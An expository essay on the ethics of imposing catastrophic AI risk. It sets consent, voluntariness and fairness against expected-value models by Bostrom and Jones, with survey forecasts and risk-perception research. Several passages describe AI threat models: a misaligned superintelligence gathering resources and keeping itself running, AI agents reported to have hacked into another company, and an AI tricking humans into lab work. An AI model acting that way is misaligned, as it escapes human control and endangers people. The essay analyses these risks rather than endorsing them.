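# Consent, voluntariness and fairness in the ethics of imposing catastrophic AI risk

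## What does it mean to impose a risk, and why does AI raise the question?

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy that deals with actions that might harm other people but are not certain to. Its usual examples are road traffic, polluting factories and nuclear power. Some writers now apply it to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because some of the people building AI believe it could kill most or all of humanity, and almost nobody who would die has had a say in whether to take that risk.

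The mathematician Olle Häggström opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) by describing a taxi passenger travelling with two close relatives. As they near a canal, the bridge starts to lift for a ship, and the impatient driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passengers sensibly decline.

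Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In August 2025 Altman had to decide whether to release a model called GPT-5. As in the taxi case, the aim was harmless, to give millions of customers a useful product, but Häggström saw some chance of a terrible outcome, an AI able and inclined to take control of the world from humans. He lists three differences. The taxi passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. The stakes are far larger. And unlike the driver, who asked the passengers, Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives the release might endanger.

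Häggström thinks each difference strengthens the case for restraint. His view of the stakes is open to dispute, since a widely used AI might also do vastly more good than saving someone five minutes, but he holds that the possible harm still exceeds the intended good by many orders of magnitude. The difference in whether people are asked to accept the risk would remain even if the benefits were enormous and engineers could state the odds exactly.

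### Risk as a number and risk as an act

In ordinary speech a risk is a situation in which something bad may or may not happen. Technical writers use the word more exactly, and *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) distinguishes five uses. A risk can be an unwanted event, as when lung cancer is called a risk for smokers. It can also be a probability, as when we say that the risk that smoking shortens a smoker's life may be as high as 50%. Professional risk analysts usually mean an expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk*, this usage entered the field with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety and is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines.

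In Hansson's seat belt example, a region can expect 300 road deaths a year if belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, chance evens out, and about 100 more people a year will die if belts are optional. Here the expected value is a good guide to what will happen, and a government that wants fewer deaths can safely follow it.

Hansson points out that people take, run or impose risks, and an expected value does not show which. A risk imposition is an act or policy that exposes other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm happens. Someone who throws a brick off a tall building without checking the street imposes a risk on anyone who might be passing, even if the brick hits bare pavement. Everyone who drives a car through a town also imposes a risk on the people there, though a milder one.

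A risk is voluntary when a person knowingly takes it and could reasonably have avoided it, so voluntariness is a matter of degree. A weekend rock climber takes a risk voluntarily, while a woman who breathes the smoke from her neighbour's coal stove does not. A miner in a town with little other work falls somewhere in between.

Informed consent is a person's own agreement, given with relevant knowledge and the power to refuse. A patient gives it before an operation, after the surgeon has explained what could go wrong. The taxi passengers could have given it too, since they know the odds and can stop the car by refusing. People can therefore consent to a risk that somebody else imposes, so an imposed risk is not necessarily unwelcome.

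Whether a risk is fairly distributed depends on who bears it and who benefits from it. Hansson describes a polluting industry in Sweden that would pass a standard risk-benefit analysis because its economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the total damage to health. Yet the people who live next to the plant bear all of the health damage and receive a much smaller share of the money. People may consent to an unfair distribution, as the neighbours might if the alternative to the plant is unemployment. A government could also spread a small risk evenly over every citizen without asking any of them.

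Hansson thinks that some long public disputes arise partly from this difference between a risk and the act of risking. Defenders of nuclear power stress how small the risks are, but opponents object to the act of risking an improbable calamity, so lower estimates of the risk don't address their objection.

### One expected-value sum

Häggström applies expected value to AI with a deliberately small probability. If the release of a new model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be

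8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He does not let the figure settle the matter, however. The sum multiplies a tiny probability by a gigantic loss, and decision theorists have long argued over whether such products deserve trust. Hansson supplies one reason for doubt. The seat-belt figure is reliable because deaths average out over many accidents, whereas a nuclear war, or anything on that scale, has no long series of repetitions to average over. In Häggström's example no release would ever kill 8,000 people; it would kill nobody or everybody. His own position is that the figure deserves very serious weight but cannot by itself prove a release forbidden.

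Nobody can insist on zero risk, since even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in disaster. So people who accept the reasoning still have to decide how much risk is too much. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, would accept at most a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other threats. By the arithmetic above, that is 160 million expected deaths. Häggström warns against treating such a limit as a separate allowance for every new model, because the risks would accumulate. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

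Fuller analyses, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper on when to build superintelligence, also count the potential gains from AI. These calculations normally leave out whether the people at risk have given permission. The answer would be 8,000 whether all eight billion people had agreed or none had heard of the project. An analyst could in principle define outcomes broadly enough to count exposing someone to a risk against her will as a loss in itself, but the analyst would then have already decided that consent matters.

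### How likely people think a catastrophe is

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes control from humans. The main concern is superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Häggström argues that such a machine is possible and may arrive fairly soon. Its makers would need to give it goals that fit human values, a task researchers call alignment. If they fail, it may put some other goal ahead of human welfare. Gathering resources and keeping itself running would help it reach almost any goal.

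In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked into another company from inside OpenAI to solve a problem, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the leading companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. This is his personal view, not the company's, and he considers the risk from today's models low, according to the Financial Express in *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind current AI, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" in an interview covered by the International Business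 Times in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

When Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies going public customarily disclose a long list of dangers, so the statement partly reflects legal caution, but it is still a developer's own account of its product.

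Survey estimates vary widely, in large part because the questions concern different events. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). They were asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills, within five years, more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. The institute gives the experts' median answers separately for slow and rapid AI progress. A Bloomberg column, carried by the Greek news site Insider.gr in September, gives medians that don't assume either pace of progress.

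| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The forecasters disagreed, among other things, about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into action before one reached this size. Experts and superforecasters had also disagreed in an earlier forecasting tournament, which Digital Watch described in *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* The experts put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%. The moral question remains even at low estimates. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.1% by 2030, applied to a tenth of humanity, comes to about 800,000 expected deaths, a hundred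 times the figure in Häggström's example.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher percentages, but they are not estimates of the chance of extinction. The study counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable damage to such things as democratic institutions, so a purely financial disaster would qualify. It used the Delphi method, a survey in several rounds in which respondents see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating only the kinds they knew. Assuming that companies and governments carry on as now, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The highest figure, for AI systems with dangerous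 capabilities, was 21.5%, and it fell to about 12% when they assumed cost-effective precautions. Saeri and colleagues caution that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that their respondents were not forecasters with a track record.

That doubt applies less to their finding about who bears the risk, which closely matches the taxi case. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible. Air travel and medicines have the same split, but in those fields binding standards and liability law give the responsible parties a reason to protect the vulnerable ones. Saeri and colleagues find that such arrangements are new or missing for AI.

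Other specialists reject the extinction forecasts. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be possible to prove or disprove, as Scripps News reported in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts the common scenario of an engineered plague, because a virus assembles only if the sequence, temperature and order of assembly are all right, and a single misplaced piece ruins it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group, however, finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking a human into doing the laboratory work. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks extinction is the most likely outcome.

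Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. Hansson observes that for a layperson, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk, and that being rational does not require treating experts as infallible. The experts could be overestimating or underestimating the risk.

### The Trinity test

Scientists had made a similar decision before. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, wondered whether the first nuclear explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it would not, but because the stakes were so high, three of them examined the problem more closely. In their report, which Häggström dates to 1946, they found ignition very unlikely but ended by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". By then the project had already exploded its first bomb, in the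 Trinity test of July 1945. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model could probably not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, said that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks", and released it.

Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but that is a poor defence of the decision, because the people who made it did not know. Hansson gives a similar example, in which an engineer lets a single very heavy transport cross a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing, although she could have reinforced it. The bridge holds, but saying that she therefore acted rightly goes against what most people mean by "rightly". Judging decisions by their outcomes also gives no guidance to the people making them, since nobody can know the outcome beforehand.

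A fair judgment has to rest on what the decision-makers could know at the time, and an expected-value calculation is one disciplined way of making it. Suppose the Manhattan Project physicists had honestly weighed the risk of ending the world against every benefit of the bomb, and had found that the expected benefits were greater. They would still have asked nobody outside a secret project. Häggström doubts that consent of the medical kind can work for eight billion people and wants democratic consent instead. A reader who trusts the calculation may wonder why either is necessary. If the expected outcome has been calculated, does it matter morally that nobody asked the people exposed?

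## What do expected-value analyses of AI risk count, and what do they leave out?

How much it matters to ask people for their consent to AI risk depends partly on what the expected-value analysis counts. Asking them adds little if the analysis already includes everything they could reasonably object to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have each made a detailed attempt to weigh the dangers of advanced AI against its benefits.

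Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what launch date for superintelligence would be best for people alive today. His baseline is a world without superintelligence, where disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day and the rest of us will die within decades. He expects that an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, but a misaligned one could kill everyone. Since both paths are dangerous, he compares how long people can expect to live on each.

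### The 97% threshold

Bostrom's first model has only two options, launching now or never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes the average living person has 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant risk, people would live for about 1,400 years on average.

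Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Expected remaining life after a launch is then (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so on these assumptions a launch lengthens expected life as long as the chance of extinction is below about 97%. At a risk of 96%, for instance, expected life is 0.04 × 1,400 = 56 years, which is more than 40, although everybody dies at the launch in 24 cases out of 25.

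The general form uses yearly death rates. A person who faces the same chance m of dying every year has a life expectancy of 1/m. Call the death rate before superintelligence m0 (here 1/40) and the rate after a successful launch m1 (here 1/1,400). Let q0 and q1 stand for the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching is worth q0/m0, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching therefore comes out ahead if

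x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

If quality of life stays the same, this again gives 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people live 60 more years instead of 40, m1 becomes 1/60 and the threshold falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years are also twice as good as life today, the threshold rises to 67%.

The formula gives the extinction risk at which two life expectancies are equal, and does not estimate how likely extinction is. The answer depends heavily on how much longer people would live. Bostrom calls the figure of 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But the figure depends on medicine that does not exist and assumes that everyone would receive it.

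### Waiting, discounting and aversion to risk

In Bostrom's second model, people can wait while researchers make AI safer, but some die each year before they can benefit. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by two percentage points. During that year, 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes, and each loses an 80% chance of a very long life. This lowers the average chance of a very long life by two points, so the gain and loss almost cancel out.

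If r is the rate at which the risk shrinks, Bostrom's equations put the exact break-even risk at

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best policy is to wait until the risk falls to a break-even point and then launch. If the risk falls by 10% a year, that point is just under 19%, and the wait is about eight months from a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years from 50%. If safety research halves the risk every year, the break-even point is about 3.4% and the waits are 2.6 and 3.9 years. If research achieves nothing, waiting doesn't help, and the best policy under the formula is to launch immediately, even at a risk of 95%. Long waits are best under the formula only when the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

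Two adjustments make the model more cautious. The first is discounting, which values a year of life less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the extra centuries lose most of their weight, while an early death keeps nearly all of its weight. The second is risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them at once on tails. Bostrom represents this reluctance with a curve, taken from health economics studies, on which each additional year is worth a little less than the one before. Assuming a better quality of life after the launch makes the model less cautious.

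The table shows how these changes affect the simple choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom gives the first two thresholds, and the other three follow from his formulas and parameter values.

| Assumptions | Highest extinction risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 more years of life | 97% |
| 60 more years of life | 33% |
| 1,400 more years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
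| The same, with life twice as good after the launch | 72% |
| The same, with aversion to risk as well | 61% |

Bostrom's later models divide the time before a launch into two phases. In the first, researchers can study only the forerunners of superintelligence. In the second, they have a system that is capable enough but not yet in general use, and he expects safety work to go much faster because they can study the system itself. In these models, the best plan is often to reach the second phase quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

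One version of Bostrom's model adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would pass a test 80% of the time. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom notes that their value depends on whether decision-makers are willing to change their plans in response to the results, but he does not model who those decision-makers are.

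### Giving priority to the worse off

The thresholds above give a benefit the same weight whoever receives it. Much work on public policy instead gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and Bostrom finds that this prioritarian weighting favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if superintelligence goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. The old and the sick are also less able to wait for better odds. Bostrom notes that people in poorer countries have somewhat fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

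The best date to launch superintelligence depends heavily on who counts as worse off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, a person who has reached about seventy has had a complete life and gains little from more years. The young are then worse off, since an early launch might deprive them of a normal lifespan, and the best date moves much later. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks extra years after seventy seem unattractive mainly because illness and loneliness often accompany them, and that a successful superintelligence would remove much of that illness and loneliness. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

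Prioritarian weighting adds one kind of fairness to the calculation, but it does not show that anyone has consented to the risk. An analyst who uses it attributes to poor and elderly people an interest in an early launch, then gives that interest extra weight. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that what people say they want may differ from the interests attributed to them in this way. They may think AI is more dangerous than the analyst does, or an old woman may prefer a later launch for her grandchild's sake.

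### Jones's cut-offs

The main benefit in Bostrom's analysis is longer life, whereas Jones starts with money. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks under what conditions society should continue or stop rapid AI progress. The cut-offs below come from his November 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*.

Jones considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, rather than the 2% Americans are used to, but carries a 1% chance of ending humanity in each year of use. He says he made up the 1% for illustration. To compare the two, he uses American estimates that value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the $40,000 an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gained, so using the AI is worthwhile. If the yearly risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, and society should stop using it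 at once.

As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and at ten times consumption the gamble is no longer worth taking. How soon they reach that point depends on the utility function, the formula that converts consumption into well-being. Economists often describe it by a number, gamma, that measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When gamma is 1, people continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When gamma is 2, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer, and accept a 4% chance.

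In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk that everyone faces when the AI is adopted. He asks how high this risk can be before a planner who adds up everyone's well-being should refuse to adopt the AI.

| Highest acceptable extinction risk | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
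| Gamma just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Gamma 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Gamma 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When gamma is 2 or 3, well-being has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth adds little to an already comfortable life and justifies almost no risk. Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the risk he would accept, is 2%, close to the strictest of these figures. Longer life has a much larger effect. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a lower extinction risk are "in the same units", since both concern the chance of staying alive, so the gain from longer life does not shrink as people grow richer. A population whose life expectancy would rise from 100 to 200 years has reason to accept a risk of more than one in four.

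Bostrom and Jones disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Jones gets cautious results when he counts material gains and permissive ones when he counts longer lives, as Bostrom does. On either analysis, someone who doubts that AI will greatly extend life has good reason to be cautious.

Jones notes that his analysis leaves out investment in safety, which might reduce the risk, and that it might be best to delay until it has. He also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He recognises that many people see a moral difference between the two, and that taking it into account could lower the cut-offs. Bostrom also treats them as equivalent, in a footnote that allows the risk in his model to stand for the expected share of the population that dies.

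### Counting people who do not exist yet

Both analyses look very different to a longtermist, someone who thinks the effects on future generations are among the most important things about our choices now. In *Full speed ahead!*, his essay on Bostrom's paper, Häggström quotes a claim Bostrom made in 2013 when writing about future generations. Bostrom held that lowering existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss, by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

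A hundred times a million is 100 million lives, and a millionth of a percentage point is one part in 100 million. The claim therefore implies at least 10^16 future lives, or ten thousand trillion. Applied to the one-in-a-million chance of extinction that Häggström used in his earlier example, the expected loss is

10,000,000,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000,000,000

or 10 billion deaths, if a life that never begins counts as a death. The same chance produced 8,000 expected deaths when only people now alive counted. On the longtermist sum, a one-in-a-million risk is worse than the certain death of everybody on Earth, provided that somebody else survives to rebuild.

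Whether future people count affects the result far more than the discount rate does. Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves the alternative for later work. He notes that his 2003 research found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made the long future safer.

Longtermism does not always recommend caution, however. When Jones gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation also lives longer. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. The population then doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve this. Whatever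 the calculation recommends, people in the distant future cannot take part in the decision.

### What has no place in the formulas

Bostrom's inputs are death rates, quality of life, the discount rate, risk aversion, the chance of catastrophe and the speed of safety work. The best launch date doesn't depend on whether anybody agreed to the risk, and neither does Häggström's figure of 8,000 expected deaths. A company that launched in secret would therefore have the same best date as one that first held a worldwide referendum. A public body might be more careful than a company, which would lower the chance of catastrophe and change the date. But the analysis would then count a referendum only as a way of making the launch safer, and would give an equally careful company no reason to hold one.

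Jones's algebra is similar in that population size appears in both the benefit and the cost, so it cancels out. A planner gambling with eight billion lives gets the same cut-off as a hermit gambling with his own. That simplification is reasonable for many purposes, but it leaves out the fact that the planner needs some authority to act for everyone else, whereas the hermit's gamble wrongs nobody.

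Averages also hide disagreement. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everybody's life. By Bostrom's first formula, someone with 5 years left gains from a launch if the risk is below 80%, while someone with 60 years left gains only if it is below 25%. At a risk of 50%, only the first person gains. Jones observes that poor people may be more willing to gamble for higher living standards than rich or very cautious people. With most risks, people can choose for themselves, as when one neighbour takes up motorcycling and the other doesn't. But nobody can opt out of a risk of human extinction, so somebody has to choose one level of risk for people who would reasonably choose differently.

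The distribution of benefits raises a related problem. Bostrom says that people who take part in a successful launch may gain disproportionate profits and glory, and that the leading country may gain more than others, but he leaves these questions outside his paper. If only one person in ten received the 1,400-year life and the rest kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. Launching would still be worthwhile under the formula at any risk below 77%, so nine people in ten could face a large chance of death for no extra years.

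### The patient who signs the form

Bostrom prefers a medical comparison to other writers' comparison with Russian roulette. He imagines a patient with severe heart disease who can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing daily chance of a fatal attack. Bypass surgery carries a much higher chance of immediate death, but if it succeeds she gains many years in better health. The roulette player would be safe if he put the gun down, but the patient is in danger with or without surgery.

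Bostrom's comparison of AI development to surgery is sound in this respect. Anyone who calls for a halt to AI has to reckon with the people who will die of curable diseases during the halt, and who have not agreed to that either. But in his example, the patient is also the person who decides. If she refuses consent, the surgeon may not operate, even if he has correctly calculated that surgery would triple her life expectancy.

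Bostrom says a patient's decision should depend on factors including her tolerance for risk and how much she values years far in the future. A real patient supplies these values herself, but in his models the analyst chooses them, using a single value of each for all of humanity. The formula for a patient's choice thus becomes a formula for a planner's choice, with no step in which the patient authorizes the planner to decide for her.

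Surgeons may operate on an unconscious accident victim without her consent because she would die before she could answer, and they presume that she would want to live. The case for treating an early AI launch as a similar emergency is weaker, because most people can answer, and the waits in Bostrom's tables, often months or years, leave some time to ask them. Presuming consent is also much harder to justify once some patients have said no. A closer medical parallel would be a single operation on every patient in a hospital at once, when some have asked for it, others have refused, and all will live or die together.

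### Häggström's objection and Bostrom's replies

Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom says "not a word about consent", which Häggström thinks reveals a "shockingly elitist mindset". Häggström would accept the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, because requiring everyone's, he admits, would amount to a ban.

The critic is right about what the paper omits. The charge of elitism is harder to sustain, since a cardiologist who publishes survival rates does no wrong by leaving out consent forms, and Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also counts the loss of democratic oversight among the dangers of a badly designed pause. But he ends with practical advice about when to hurry and when to slow down, and when he discusses policy, he treats public opinion mostly as a hazard. He thinks a government moratorium is less likely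 to last too long if it results from "technocratic pragmatics" than if it follows a broad political movement against AI. A reader who believes the public has a right to decide would see such a movement as an exercise of that right.

Häggström also objects to the restriction to people now alive. He suspects that it lets Bostrom disown the conclusions, as merely what one moral view implies, while they still influence policymakers. Bostrom has indeed told other critics online that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that it may be one component of a more complicated position. If ethics is complicated, he thinks, it helps to work out what each component implies before combining them. This method is common and useful in philosophy, but the components still have to be combined before anyone acts on the result.

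He replied to critics of the 97% figure that it shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be highly misleading. The reply is consistent with his formulas but fits less easily with the claim in the paper's abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting".

Another objection to Bostrom's first model is that it ranks a 97% chance of universal death equally with a policy of killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years, which almost anyone would call monstrous. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the outcomes were identical on every measure the analyst uses. If so, how a death comes about can matter apart from the outcomes the model measures. People who insist on consent also believe this,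 though they would add that launching a superintelligence is itself something that particular people do to others.

Häggström also expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that most people would think it absurd to be asked. He may be right, but he offers no survey to support this.

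## Do people judge risks by consent, control and fairness?

Häggström believes that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in exchange for a thousand-year life. This is a claim about psychology, and researchers have studied similar questions since the 1960s. Some used records of accidents and spending to infer which risks people accept. Others asked people how dangerous, frightening and voluntary various hazards were. Both kinds of research suggest that people care about more than the expected number of deaths. It is harder to establish whether they care about consent in particular, because the risks people have least say over also tend to be the ones that could kill the most people at once.

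### The factor of a thousand

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr argued that societies find an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and costs by trial and error. If so, accident records should reveal what people are willing to accept. He plotted the estimated risk of death from various activities against their estimated benefit per person in dollars. Voluntary activities lay near one curve, and involuntary ones, such as the supply of electric power, lay near another far below it. He concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones (quoted in Otway and Cohen, *Revealed Preferences*, 1975).

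If a hobby gives its followers a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying each year, Starr's estimate implies that people would tolerate a power station with the same benefit only if its yearly risk of death were no more than about one in a million. Starr also found that the accepted risk rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

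Later writers often cited Starr's results without his caveats. Otway and Cohen feared that some readers were treating the results as laws of human behaviour, so they fitted new curves to the same data. The involuntary curve was based on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position was arbitrary and Otway and Cohen left it out. They also subtracted two dollars an hour from miners' wages as pay for the work itself, since only the rest could be compensation for danger.

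The table shows how much more risk people would accept if the benefit doubled. The last column follows from the exponents of the new curves.

| Data | Original rule | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Miners' extra pay for danger | 8 times | 2 times |
| Voluntary activities | 8 times | about 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities | 8 times | about 64 times |

Because the slopes differ so much, the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks depends on where one measures it. The refitted curves even cross, and beyond the crossing they imply that people accept more involuntary than voluntary risk for the same benefit. The data points are also uncertain. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, while a different method gave about $100, and with so few points, changing one can move the whole curve. Otway and Cohen therefore called any numerical ratio drawn from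 these data "speculative", but they still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk play an important part in what people accept.

The method has a deeper problem for anyone interested in consent, because it treats exposure as acceptance. That is reasonable for a hobby, which people can give up. But people cannot easily refuse an involuntary risk, so the level they live with may reflect what governments and companies imposed on them. Starr partly recognized this problem, warning that the influence of authorities or dogma can affect how much involuntary risk the public accepts.

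### Asking people directly

Accident records also don't show how dangerous people believed an activity to be. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues directly asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power. The participants generally thought that current risks were too high. They considered higher risks acceptable for activities they found more beneficial, as Starr would have expected.

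They also rated the hazards on nine attributes, including whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how familiar it is, how much they dread it, and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once.

For *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared the League members with students, members of a business club and professional risk experts. Each person gave the least risky activity a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. The club members ranked it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky than the lay groups did. The experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean expected deaths, because their scores closely matched the number of people each activity kills in a year. The lay groups' scores matched it only moderately well.

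Respondents rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of the scale on all the attributes. They saw it as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic and dreadful, whereas they judged X-rays, which also involve radiation, to be more voluntary and familiar. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. Slovic and his co-authors concluded that this fear of disaster explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's high risk score and its low death toll.

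Across all 30 activities, four things predicted the League members' and students' scores almost perfectly: how much people dreaded the hazard, how likely an accident was to be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. Voluntariness and control were not needed for the prediction. None of the nine attributes was related to the experts' scores.

Fairness was not one of the nine attributes, but it appears in the group's later work. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) list characteristics that affect people's attitudes to hazards but are missing from summary statistics. They include voluntariness, controllability, the threat to future generations, and whether the people who bear a risk get a fair share of the benefits. The authors did not know how much weight each characteristic deserved and called for serious research on the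 question.

They also doubted that averages capture what matters to people about a risk. A single take-off or landing shortens a passenger's life expectancy by an average of 15 minutes, but each passenger loses either nothing or far more than that. They cited research on lung cancer patients who cared as much about the possibility of dying during surgery as about its effect on their life expectancy. Bostrom's simplest model would count only the effect on life expectancy.

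Lay people and experts judge risks differently partly because lay people get some facts wrong. In another of the group's studies, people judged homicide about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many. Slovic and colleagues explain such mistakes by how easily people recall dramatic deaths, which newspapers also report more often. Someone may therefore rate a hazard as very risky because she overestimates the deaths, because she objects to how it came about, or both.

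### Consent or catastrophe?

If people mainly object to having a risk forced on them, their ratings should depend heavily on voluntariness. The three psychologists did not design their research to test this, but their data let them examine it. *Facts and Fears* (2009), an anonymous blogger's summary of another chapter they wrote in 1980, reports their tentative conclusion that people may want strict controls on involuntary hazards because those hazards are often catastrophic, not because they are involuntary. It also reports that perceived benefit was more strongly linked to acceptability than voluntariness was.

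People also react more strongly to one accident that kills many people than to many small accidents that kill the same number in total. Some analysts have therefore proposed giving large accidents extra weight, though experts disagree about how. Bostrom's and Jones's analyses of AI don't include this extra weight.

Slovic's 1987 review of the field confirmed that the attributes overlap closely, citing results from factor analysis, a statistical method that groups attributes whose ratings rise and fall together. One group, which he called dread risk, combined lack of control, dread, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Another, unknown risk, covered whether a hazard is new, hard to observe or slow to take effect. The hazards that people consider unfair are thus largely the ones they also consider uncontrollable and catastrophic.

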